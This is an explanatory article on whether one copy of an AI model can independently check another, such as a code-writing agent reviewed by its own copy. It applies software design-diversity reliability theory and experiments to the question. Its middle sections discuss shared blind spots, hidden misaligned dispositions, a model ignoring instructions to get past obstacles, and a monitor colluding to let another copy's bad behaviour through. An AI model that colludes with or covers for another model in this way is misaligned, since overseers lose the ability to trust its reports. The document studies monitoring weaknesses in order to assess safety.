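# Common-mode failure and same-model monitoring: can a copy of an AI model count as an independent check?

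## What a monitor is for and what independence would buy

In same-model monitoring, one copy of an AI model checks what another copy produces. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes a change to a program and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. A second agent then reads the proposal, looks through the surrounding code, runs parts of it and comments on whatever seems wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the writer and the reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". The reviewer reads every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

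A safety case for the pair (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to include an estimate of how often the writer will leave a security hole in a change and the reviewer will pass it. Multiplying the writer's small error rate by the reviewer's small miss rate gives a valid estimate only if the two failures are independent, and most of the difficulty is in establishing whether they are.

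Developers use a copy as the monitor mainly because it is capable. Agents write more code than people can read closely, and a weaker model may be unable to follow what the strongest one has done, so the strongest model may be the only automated reviewer capable enough. OpenAI has also built a reviewer that approves or refuses certain actions of an agent before they run, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that more powerful models did better in that role. But researchers also call monitoring by a copy "untrusted monitoring", because nobody has shown the copy to be trustworthy. A developer who could show that would also have shown that the agent writing the code is trustworthy, since both are the same model.

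### Faults, failures and demands

In safety engineering, a failure is an event in which a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. A fault is the cause, such as a design mistake or a broken part. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) place the error between the two. An error is an incorrect internal state that the system may still correct before it fails. A program can contain a fault for years without failing, until an input triggers it.

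A demand is one occasion on which the system must respond correctly. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, it is a dangerous condition in the plant; for the Codex pair, it is one change to write and check. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it meets in use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, so a figure from one mix of demands does not carry over to another. They also explain why probabilities apply to software even though it is deterministic, which is an old objection. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but failure is still a matter of chance because nobody knows which demands will come next. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell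 B nuclear reactor in England had a required pfd of 1 in 10,000, and the regulator later accepted 1 in 1,000.

Redundancy means having more components than the job needs, so that the system still works if one fails. In the simplest form, two channels monitor the same plant, each with its own sensors, computer and actuators, and either can shut the plant down on its own. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. If they fail because of something they share, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

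The Codex pair fits this picture, with one adjustment. Harm requires the writer to make an unsound change and the reviewer to miss it, so safety depends on how often the reviewer misses the unsound changes this writer makes. How the reviewer treats sound changes affects little besides how often it raises false alarms.

### The multiplication

For any two channels, the chance that both fail on a demand is

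P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Statistical independence means that knowing the first channel failed does not change the probability that the second fails. The last term then equals the second channel's own pfd. If two independent channels each failed on 1 in 10,000 demands, both would fail together on 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸).

A pfd of 1 in 100 million would be very hard to demonstrate directly. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 test demands without a failure. By the same arithmetic, 1 in 100 million takes about 460 million. At 100,000 pull requests a day, that is more than twelve years of reviewing, and someone would have to establish whether each outcome was right. Multiplying two pfds of 1 in 10,000 is appealing because it seems to give the same assurance from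 two tests of 46,000 demands each.

Everything depends on the second term. With two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands, the result runs as follows:

| How often the second channel fails on demands that defeat the first | Failure rate of the pair |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independence) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every time | 1 in 10,000 |

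A second channel that catches nine out of ten of the first channel's failures is useful, but the pair still fails a thousand times as often as it would if the two channels failed independently.

Developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. Engineers have long tried to avoid shared design faults by having separate teams write different versions of a program, which is called design diversity, and they have often described the versions as "independent". Littlewood and colleagues point out that this word describes how the teams worked, chiefly that they did not talk to each other, and implies nothing about how the programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even perfectly separate development yields versions that tend to fail together whenever some demands are harder than others. Two versions that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands can therefore be expected to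 fail together on more than 1 in a million.

Running two copies of a program as separate processes protects against a crashed machine or corrupted memory, but not against a design fault. Both copies contain the fault, so they fail together when they receive the same demand that triggers it. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying failure probabilities simplistic even for systems built to differ, because nobody has a feasible way to validate that failures are independent at the levels that matter, or strong reasons to believe they are. They accept that an assessor can validate modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent.

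A writer and a reviewer are less alike than two identical shutdown programs, because they receive different instructions and do different work. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change takes a broad search, while finding a flaw in one usually takes only a few targeted checks, so a model might well catch in review what it got wrong in writing. To test this, they compared the reviewer's performance on code by Codex and code by people. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. On a set of known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of those in human code. They interpret the results as showing that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

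That reading is fair for the comments, but counting comments misses any bug that both copies overlook. The set of known bugs has a similar limitation. It came from an earlier reviewing model's comments that people had then confirmed, so a bug that such models habitually miss had little chance of being included. The lower catch rate on Codex's own code could reflect shared weaknesses or a batch of bugs that happened to be harder. Trębacz and colleagues say that they have no clean direct measurement of whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

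### Three sources of joint failure

The two copies can fail together without any ill intent. Both learned from the same data by the same procedure, so if one copy misunderstands how a library handles time zones when it writes the code, the other will have the same misunderstanding when it reviews it. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that both copies make or overlook without intent or communication. Some blind spots come more from the difficulty of the situation than from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such an accident, and a taxi with quite different software might have failed there too. Any monitor can have trouble with hard cases like this, but a copy also has all the gaps specific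 to the model it is checking.

A shared hidden disposition is a tendency to act against what developers or users want, which training has left in every copy of the model and testing has not revealed. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a single misaligned agent is active through most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which only certain, perhaps very rare, inputs trigger. The usefulness of a second copy as a check depends heavily on which type is present. If the misalignment is coherent, the reviewer has the same misaligned goals as the writer during the review. A reviewer with context-dependent misalignment may be sound when it reads the change, and Anthropic accepts that agents which rarely misbehave can help supervise others, "provided we expect their alignment failures to be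 independent".

That proviso is the same condition that the multiplication requires. It is hard to satisfy in code review because the reviewer reads much of the same text as the writer, possibly including whatever triggered the writer's failure.

The disposition could be something less dramatic than a secret plan. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. Testing revealed that habit, but a copy with a similar habit that testing had missed might not consider another copy's reckless shortcut worth reporting. Anthropic considers serious outcomes unlikely, though it has become slightly less confident. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's next risk report, covering February to July 2026, raised the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

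Collusion goes a step further, in that the monitor recognises what it ought to report and knowingly lets it through to benefit the copy it is monitoring. Anthropic has had to consider this because it uses Claude models extensively to grade and monitor other Claude models during training and testing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged collusion unlikely on three grounds. First, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, a substantial minority of them chosen by methods that did not rely on the models' scores, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Second, in small experiments, a monitoring model given reason to overlook another copy's bad behaviour did nothing concerning. Third, when tested as a grader, Claude Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for its own work.

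The transcript reading is the best of this evidence because people did it, rather than models checking other models. It makes frequent collusion seem unlikely. But tens of hours of reading can't tell us much about something that happens once in 10,000 demands, and the experiments were few and relied largely on another Claude model for grading. The self-preference result is less direct evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a model can grade its own essays fairly and still keep quiet about sabotage.

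A safety case has to treat these sources separately because the same test does not cover all of them. An assessor can get a reasonable estimate of one kind of blind spot by planting known bugs of that kind in ordinary changes and counting how many the reviewer misses. That count is weak evidence about a disposition that appears only when the stakes are high, and even weaker evidence about a monitor that can tell a planted bug from a real attempt by another copy of the same model.

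### How much credit an untrusted reviewer can earn

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a safety argument that doesn't depend on how good the AI is. In what they call the dependability view, engineers treat the AI as an untrusted black box and rely on an assured guard, which is a simple, conventionally engineered checker whose correctness they can show by analysis and testing. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. AI flies the aircraft, an ordinary navigation system tracks its position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over at the boundary.

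On this view, a second copy looks like a poor choice of guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, liken reducing a model's risks by adjusting the model itself to the fox guarding the henhouse. Where a checker has to use AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want it to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable" than the system it monitors. A copy is plainly not diverse. It might be more reliable, since checking may be easier than writing, but someone would still have to demonstrate that.

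The weak point of the dependability view is that general-purpose software has no simple limit to check, such as staying inside a block of airspace. Engineers can write fixed tests for particular properties, and Anthropic does so where it can, for instance to confirm that two machines cannot exchange network traffic when they must not. But nobody can write such a test for "this change does what the user wanted and nothing else". Bloomfield and Rushby concede that where AI supplies most of a system's function, they expect checking it will probably take more AI.

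This leaves room for a second view, that an untrusted reviewer can earn some credit if there is evidence for it. The more careful proponents of this view make modest claims. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee, and in later work on reviewing an agent's actions they say that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. The minimal claim, that writer and reviewer together let through no more bad changes than the writer alone, is nearly true by definition, but it can be false in practice if people read the code less carefully because a reviewer has already checked it.

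Even the dependability view allows for a layer that nobody can fully assure. In a nuclear plant, intermediate protection reduces the number of demands that reach the assured shutdown system, and Bloomfield and Rushby would give AI-based checkers credit for doing the same. Under their scheme, if the middle layer is less reliable than estimated, the guard behind it has to step in more often, and its interventions are crude and expensive. Without that guard, the same overestimate would make the predicted rate of harm too low.

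## Calculating how often two separately built versions fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written with life-critical uses such as flight control in mind, shows how much multiplying two failure rates understates the chance of a joint failure. The derivation takes a few lines of elementary probability and is simplest for the two-channel arrangement already described.

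### Two random draws

Two things in the model are random. One is the next demand the system will meet, written X, while x stands for a particular demand. Engineers call the frequencies of the various demands the demand profile.

The other is the program, since nobody knows before a team starts work which program it will write. Eckhardt and Lee picture all the programs that a given development process could produce, each with its own probability, and treat the program a team writes as one draw from that population. One way to picture this is a company commissioning ten thousand teams to write a program to the same specification. Nobody could list all the possible programs or assign their probabilities, but the derivation doesn't require either.

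The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of that population that fails on demand x. If 300 of the ten thousand teams would deliver a program that mishandles x, then θ(x) is 0.03. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors"; the name "difficulty function" came later.) The function depends on the development process as well as the demand, so it changes when a company changes its methods. A finished program either always fails on x or never does, so the 0.03 is a measure of our uncertainty about which kind the team will deliver.

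Averaging θ over the demand profile gives E[θ(X)], the expected pfd of a version when the only thing known about it is how the team developed it.

Now let two teams work separately. Eckhardt and Lee give this an exact meaning: the two versions are independent draws from the population. For any particular demand x, the chance that both fail is then

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

This is conditional independence, which means independence given some stated fact, in this case the demand. Someone who already knows the demand learns nothing about whether the second version will fail from the failure of the first. This generous assumption rules out hints passing between the teams, and even a correction to the specification that reaches both. Littlewood and colleagues remark that advocates of design diversity might regard it as an ideal that no project can reach. So if the result still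 shows dependence, careless separation of the teams cannot be the cause.

### From one demand to all of them

In service, the next demand is unknown. The chance that both versions fail on it is the average of θ(x)² over the demand profile:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The second step uses the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The first term on the right is the answer that multiplication gives. The second term is never negative, so multiplication underestimates how often an average pair fails together unless that term is zero.

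Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that don't influence each other. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Both sets are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the chance that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 you get by multiplying their overall probabilities.

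The same result takes another form, closer to the way an assessor would use it. Dividing by the first version's pfd gives

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = E[θ(X)] + Var(θ(X)) / E[θ(X)].

The extra term appears because a failure is evidence about the demand. With the coins, one tail raises the probability of the second set of conditions from 0.5 to 0.6, so the chance of tails on the other coin rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely than usual to fail as well. For software, Littlewood compares landing an aircraft in severe wind shear with flying it straight and level in perfect weather. Programmers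 on any team are more likely to get the landing wrong, so a version that has just failed was probably handling a demand like the landing, and the other version is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

The two sides agree only when the variance is zero, and Eckhardt and Lee prove that this requires every demand to be equally difficult, apart from demands that never occur. The level of difficulty does not matter. If every demand caused exactly 40% of versions to fail, the versions would be very unreliable, but their failures would still be independent. Good software is more likely to cause no trouble on nearly all demands and occasional trouble on a few, in which case failures cannot be independent. Anyone who multiplies the average pfds is therefore assuming constant difficulty.

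At the other extreme, every demand defeats either all versions or none, so the pair fails exactly as often as one version. If a pump in Littlewood's example fails on one occasion in ten because one environment in ten stops every pump, two pumps also fail together on one occasion in ten. If instead each pump has a 10% chance of failing in every environment, both fail on one occasion in a hundred. Real cases lie between these extremes, and the average pfd does not indicate where.

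The shortfall can be large even when no demand is very hard. In one illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, every version handles the same 98.98% of demands correctly, and the hardest of the remaining demands causes only one version in ten to fail. The average pfd is about 2 in 10,000. With their figures, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6 in a million for two versions, roughly 145 times what multiplication predicts. If one version fails on a demand, the second has a 3% chance of failing too, compared with 0.02% under independence. The second version is still well worth having, since the pair fails about 34 times less often than one version alone.

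Eckhardt and Lee used these figures to study systems that decide by majority vote. Using five versions cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen by more than five orders of magnitude. To fail less than once in a billion demands, a system needed seventeen versions, rather than the five that would have been enough with independent failures.

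### Five demands and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It has five possible demands, and a team given the specification will write one of four programs. All four programs handle the first demand, which accounts for 99% of use.

| | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 | Demand 4 | Demand 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all demands | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
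| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each difficulty is the total probability of the programs that fail in that column. Demand 4 defeats programs 1, 2 and 3, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weighting the difficulties by how often the demands occur gives the pfd of a single version:

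0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

For two versions developed separately, the same sum with squared difficulties gives

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037.

Assuming independence gives a joint failure probability of 0.0058², or 0.0000336, which is about 110 times too low. Nearly all joint failures come from demands 3 and 4, which together make up less than 1% of use.

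Running one version twice gives 0.0058, because both copies come from a single draw from the population. In this example, adding a separately developed version prevents 36% of the failures, while adding a copy of the first prevents none. Multiplying the failure probabilities would predict that a second version prevents more than 99%.

Given that one version has failed, the other also fails with probability 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 0.64. Hardware engineers often estimate a similar quantity directly, without a model of difficulty. This is the β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. Littlewood reports a range of 0.07 to 0.4, for which Bourne and colleagues claimed to have some data. The example's value is above that range because its numbers were chosen to make a point. Littlewood also questions whether a single β-factor stays fixed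 as the channels improve, since developers may remove faults peculiar to one channel more easily than shared ones. Eckhardt and Lee's formula does not require it to stay fixed.

A failure is evidence about the version as well as the demand. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, point out that the model treats the choice of demand and the choice of program symmetrically. A version that fails on one demand is probably one of the worse ones, so it is more likely to fail on the next, even if the two demands are unrelated. In the example, one failure raises a version's chance of failing on a fresh demand from 0.0058 to about 0.0080. This effect is much weaker than the effect on another version facing the same demand, whose chance of failing rises to 0.64.

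### Versions built by different methods

Up to this point both versions come from the same development process, and any differences between them arise by luck. A manager can also force diversity, by requiring one team to use a different programming language, for instance, or a different way of testing. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this. Each method, A or B, assigns its own probabilities to the programs that a team might write, so each has its own difficulty function. For a particular demand, the two versions still fail independently:

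P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x).

Averaging over demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

The covariance of the two difficulties is positive if demands that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. When the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions built by different methods may in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

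Suppose there are two equally common classes of demand. A version built by method A has a 2% chance of failing on any given demand in the first class and a 10% chance in the second. For method B, the figures are reversed.

| | First class | Second class | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version built by A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Version built by B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Two A versions, both failing | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0052 |
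| One A and one B, both failing | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Multiplying the two averages | | | 0.0036 |

The variance of A's difficulty is 0.0016 and the covariance between the methods is −0.0016, so the probability of failing together is 0.0016 above the independence figure for two A versions and 0.0016 below it for an A and a B version. When an A version fails, there is still a five in six probability that the demand came from the second class. B does well on that class, so the B version's chance of failing drops from 6% to 3.3%, whereas a second A version's chance would rise to 8.7%.

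Mixing methods helps under weaker conditions than these. For any two numbers, twice their product is at most the sum of their squares. Applying this to θA(x) and θB(x) on every demand shows that an AB pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) reports that if a manager has no reason to prefer AA to BB, forcing diversity gives an expected pfd no worse than leaving it to chance, and possibly better. Littlewood gives a similar rule for systems that need only one of several channels to work, which is to use all the available methods and spread them as evenly as possible. With three methods and five channels, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC.

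The condition applies to pairs of versions, not to single versions. Littlewood and colleagues state that two methods always beat one if the reliability of the individual versions stays the same, which is too strong. Suppose a third method fails on 5% of the first class and 7% of the second. Its versions have a pfd of 0.06, the same as A's. Two of its versions fail together with probability 0.0037, but one of them and an A version fail together with probability 0.0040. The third method's versions fail together almost as rarely as independent versions would, and the mixed pair does worse because A's failure rate differs more between the two classes.

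Choosing a method only because it differs is also unwise. Suppose the second team's method fails on 30% of the first class and 6% of the second. It is weakest where A is strongest, as diversity requires, but a pair that mixes it with A fails together on 0.0060 of demands, compared with 0.0052 for two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two individually inferior methods make the best pair. Suppose one method fails on 0.1% of the first class and 13% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each version is slightly worse than an A or a B, yet the pair fails together on only 0.00013 of demands. To tell these cases apart, a manager needs failure rates for each method on each class of demand, and companies hardly ever have them.

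### Majority voting

All of this favours diversity because the system needs only one working channel. Under two-out-of-three voting, however, the system fails as soon as any two versions fail, and building the versions with different methods can make the system more likely to fail.

Even with a single method, a vote helps only on demands that most versions handle. If a demand defeats a proportion θ of versions, at least two out of three fail on it with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is less than θ when θ is below one half and more than θ when it is above. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting does at least as well on average as a single version if no demand defeats more than half of the versions. A low average pfd does not guarantee this. If failures occur only on a small set of demands that each defeat 60% of versions, every additional pair of voters makes the system worse, because a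 wrong majority becomes more likely on those demands.

Littlewood and colleagues add that, under voting, versions built by three methods can do worse than versions built by one, and that versions built by one method can do worse than no diversity at all. In one example, there are three equally common kinds of demand. Versions built by method A fail on 90% of the first and second kinds and never on the third. Method B's versions fail in the same way on the second and third kinds, and method C's on the third and first. The figures are high to keep the arithmetic short. If these demands made up one in a thousand and no version failed on any others, each failure rate would be a thousand times smaller and the order would stay the same.

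| Arrangement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One version, or three copies of it voting | 0.600 |
| Three versions by one method, voting | 0.648 |
| Three versions by three methods, voting | 0.810 |
| Three versions by three methods, any one sufficient | 0 |

Every kind of demand is hard for two of the three methods, so a majority of the versions can fail on any of them. The three versions never all fail together, so a system that needed only one of them to work would never fail. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods under two-out-of-three voting, except under constraints that nobody can check in practice. The same caution applies to any proposal to replace one AI reviewer with a panel of three that decides by majority.

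### Measuring difficulty

To calculate a probability with either formula, an assessor would need the difficulty functions. Estimating θ(x) for even one demand means running many separately developed programs on it, and a real project has two or three. Littlewood contrasts this with hardware, where engineers may have records of many pumps of one type in a small number of environments and can estimate the failure rate in each. Software has few versions and a vast number of possible inputs, so Littlewood judges that the software models "remain largely conceptual".

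Large collections of small programs are an exception, because the difficulty of each test can be measured as the proportion of programs that fail it. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) applies both models to solutions of three programming-contest problems, written by people before language models were in common use and by 14 language models. One problem had more than 15,000 usable human-written programs and 5,000 test cases. On 3,725 of those tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of programs from the commercial models. These proportions are measured counterparts of θA and θB.

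The effect of the variance term is visible in the same data. Almeida and colleagues discarded the weakest programs until the average pfd of the rest was 1 in 10,000, a level at which independence would make a pair 10,000 times as reliable as one version. Pairs of human programs were 168 times as reliable as one version, pairs from the language models' pool were 3,344 times as reliable, and mixed pairs were 6,342 times as reliable. In some pools for this problem, mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, which means that the covariance was negative, a result Almeida and colleagues describe as rare. They also warn that at such low failure rates a single leftover type of fault can dominate the result and exaggerate the gain, and contest problems are far simpler than industrial software.

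If the covariance were negative, the product of the two pfds would be an upper bound on the joint failure rate, so multiplying them would be cautious. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experimental data, it was positive for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative for a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors. Negative correlation is therefore possible, but establishing it would require large samples from both methods, and a project that had those samples would have little need for the assumption.

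### From the average pair to a particular one

The formulas give an average over all the pairs that two teams might have produced, but a safety case concerns one pair, which may be far from that average. In the five-demand example, there is a 42% chance that one team writes program 4 and the other writes something else, in which case the two versions never fail together. There is a 36% chance that both teams write program 2 or program 3. Those two programs fail on the same demands, so the pair has a pfd of 0.0085, which is worse than the average single version. The model gives an average pfd of 0.0037 for pairs, but no possible pair has that value.

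An average can also make diversity look less useful than it is. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average pfd, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the best pfd an assessor can claim with 99% confidence improves from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This would happen if the better versions all tended to share a few faults, while the additional faults of the worse versions were scattered over different demands. A second version would then help a bad first version much more than a good one. For a regulator deciding about a single plant, protection against an unusually bad version may be more valuable than a better average.

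Once the two versions exist, the population of possible programs drops out of the calculation. Let ωA(x) be 1 if version A fails on demand x and 0 if it does not, and define ωB(x) in the same way. With Q(x) for the share of demands that are x, and PA and PB for the two pfds,

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) ωA(x) ωB(x) = PA × PB + Cov(ωA(X), ωB(X)).

The sum is the total share of demands on which both versions fail. The right-hand side has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, but A and B now refer to two particular programs instead of two methods, and the only remaining uncertainty is which demand comes next. If one version is a copy of the other, the sum is PA.

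In the five-demand example, programs 1 and 2 have pfds of 0.0055 and 0.0085. Both fail on demand 4 and on no other shared demand, so their joint pfd is 0.0045. Almost all of that is covariance, since the product of their pfds is only about 0.00005. Programs 1 and 4 never fail on the same demand, so their joint pfd is zero and their covariance is slightly negative. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, which concerns the average over pairs. They compare such a result to getting two heads from two coin tosses, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

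Nobody has a complete list of the demands on which a program fails, and anyone who did would repair the program. Testers can, however, divide demands into classes and measure how often each version fails in each class. Within a class, demands still vary in difficulty, so the versions will probably fail together at least as often as independence would predict there. Writing S₁, S₂ and so on for the classes, this gives

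P(both fail) ≥ Σ P(A fails | Sᵢ) × P(B fails | Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ).

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the right-hand side as a claim limit, the lowest joint failure rate a developer should claim. The inequality describes what to expect from typical versions, and a lucky pair such as programs 1 and 4 can have a lower rate. But the regulator can reasonably ask a developer who believes a pair is lucky for evidence.

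A reactor's shutdown system might receive 90% of its demands at full power and 10% during start-up. Suppose each of its two versions fails on 1 in 10,000 full-power demands and 1 in 100 start-up demands, so its overall probability of failure on demand is about 1.1 in 1,000. Multiplying the overall figures suggests that both versions fail on about 1.2 demands in a million. Multiplying within each class first and then averaging gives about 10 in a million, more than eight times as many, from the same test results. Dividing start-up into finer classes could raise this lower limit again. The true rate might be anywhere from the lower limit up to 1.1 in 1,000, the rate if both versions fail on exactly the same demands, and separate tests of the two versions cannot narrow that range. To narrow it, the testers would have to run both versions on the same demands and count how often they fail together.

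## What experiments with separately written programs found

Counting joint failures requires several versions of the same program, and few companies will pay for more than two. In the 1980s, university researchers got many more by having students write them. They were studying N-version programming, the form of design diversity in which every version runs on each input and the system acts on the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether the versions fail independently.

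### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all in Pascal and from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It evaluates fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

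Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from those of a reference program, which had already undergone several million tests.

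The programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures in a million tests.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more versions should fail on the same test by chance. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the observed failure rates, the probability that no version fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one version fails, P₁, is a sum of 27 similar products, one for each version. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million tests, that comes to about 127 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the blog Shape of Code, but the actual number was 1,255.

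| Versions failing on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

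Shared teaching at one university cannot explain the result, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. But the experiment used one small program, whose versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the finding would extend to other programs.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

The failures came from 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, all of which were among the 231.

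Programs that share a mistake don't always fail together, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. This fault caused each of their versions to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused more than one version to fail on the same test in only eight cases.

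Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. They attributed this to some special cases in the input that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, three points that are almost in line could cause errors in one programmer's comparison of angles and another's calculation of a circle through the points, even though the two faulty passages of code would look unrelated.

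*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes another way that programs with unrelated faults can fail together. Suppose an output should be true whenever any one of several conditions is true, and should be false on only 1 demand in 10. Two programs have unrelated faults, each of which wrongly makes some condition true on 1 demand in 100. A fault has no effect when the output should be true anyway, so each program fails on only 1 demand in 1,000. If these failures were independent, the programs would fail together on 1 demand in a million. But both can fail only on the same tenth of demands, so they fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

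The launch interceptor program contains many "any one of these" rules, and Bishop thinks it could be close to a worst case for this masking effect, which might raise joint failures by one or two orders of magnitude. That is a reason not to assume that other software would show as large an excess of joint failures as Knight and Leveson found. Even so, independence can't be assumed, because the navigation programs in a later NASA experiment had little scope for such masking and still failed together. Two of their faults were dissimilar, but both affected the module that identifies broken sensors and tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed.

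Bishop also reports an example of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. Researchers took different programs for a reactor protection system, switched on individual faults, and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often. In the pairs with the strongest negative correlation, one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so at least one program was right on every demand.

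### How much the extra versions helped

Redundancy still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives an average failure rate of 37 per million for all the three-version majority-voting systems that could be built from the 27 programs, compared with 698 per million for a single version. Voting therefore cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 19.

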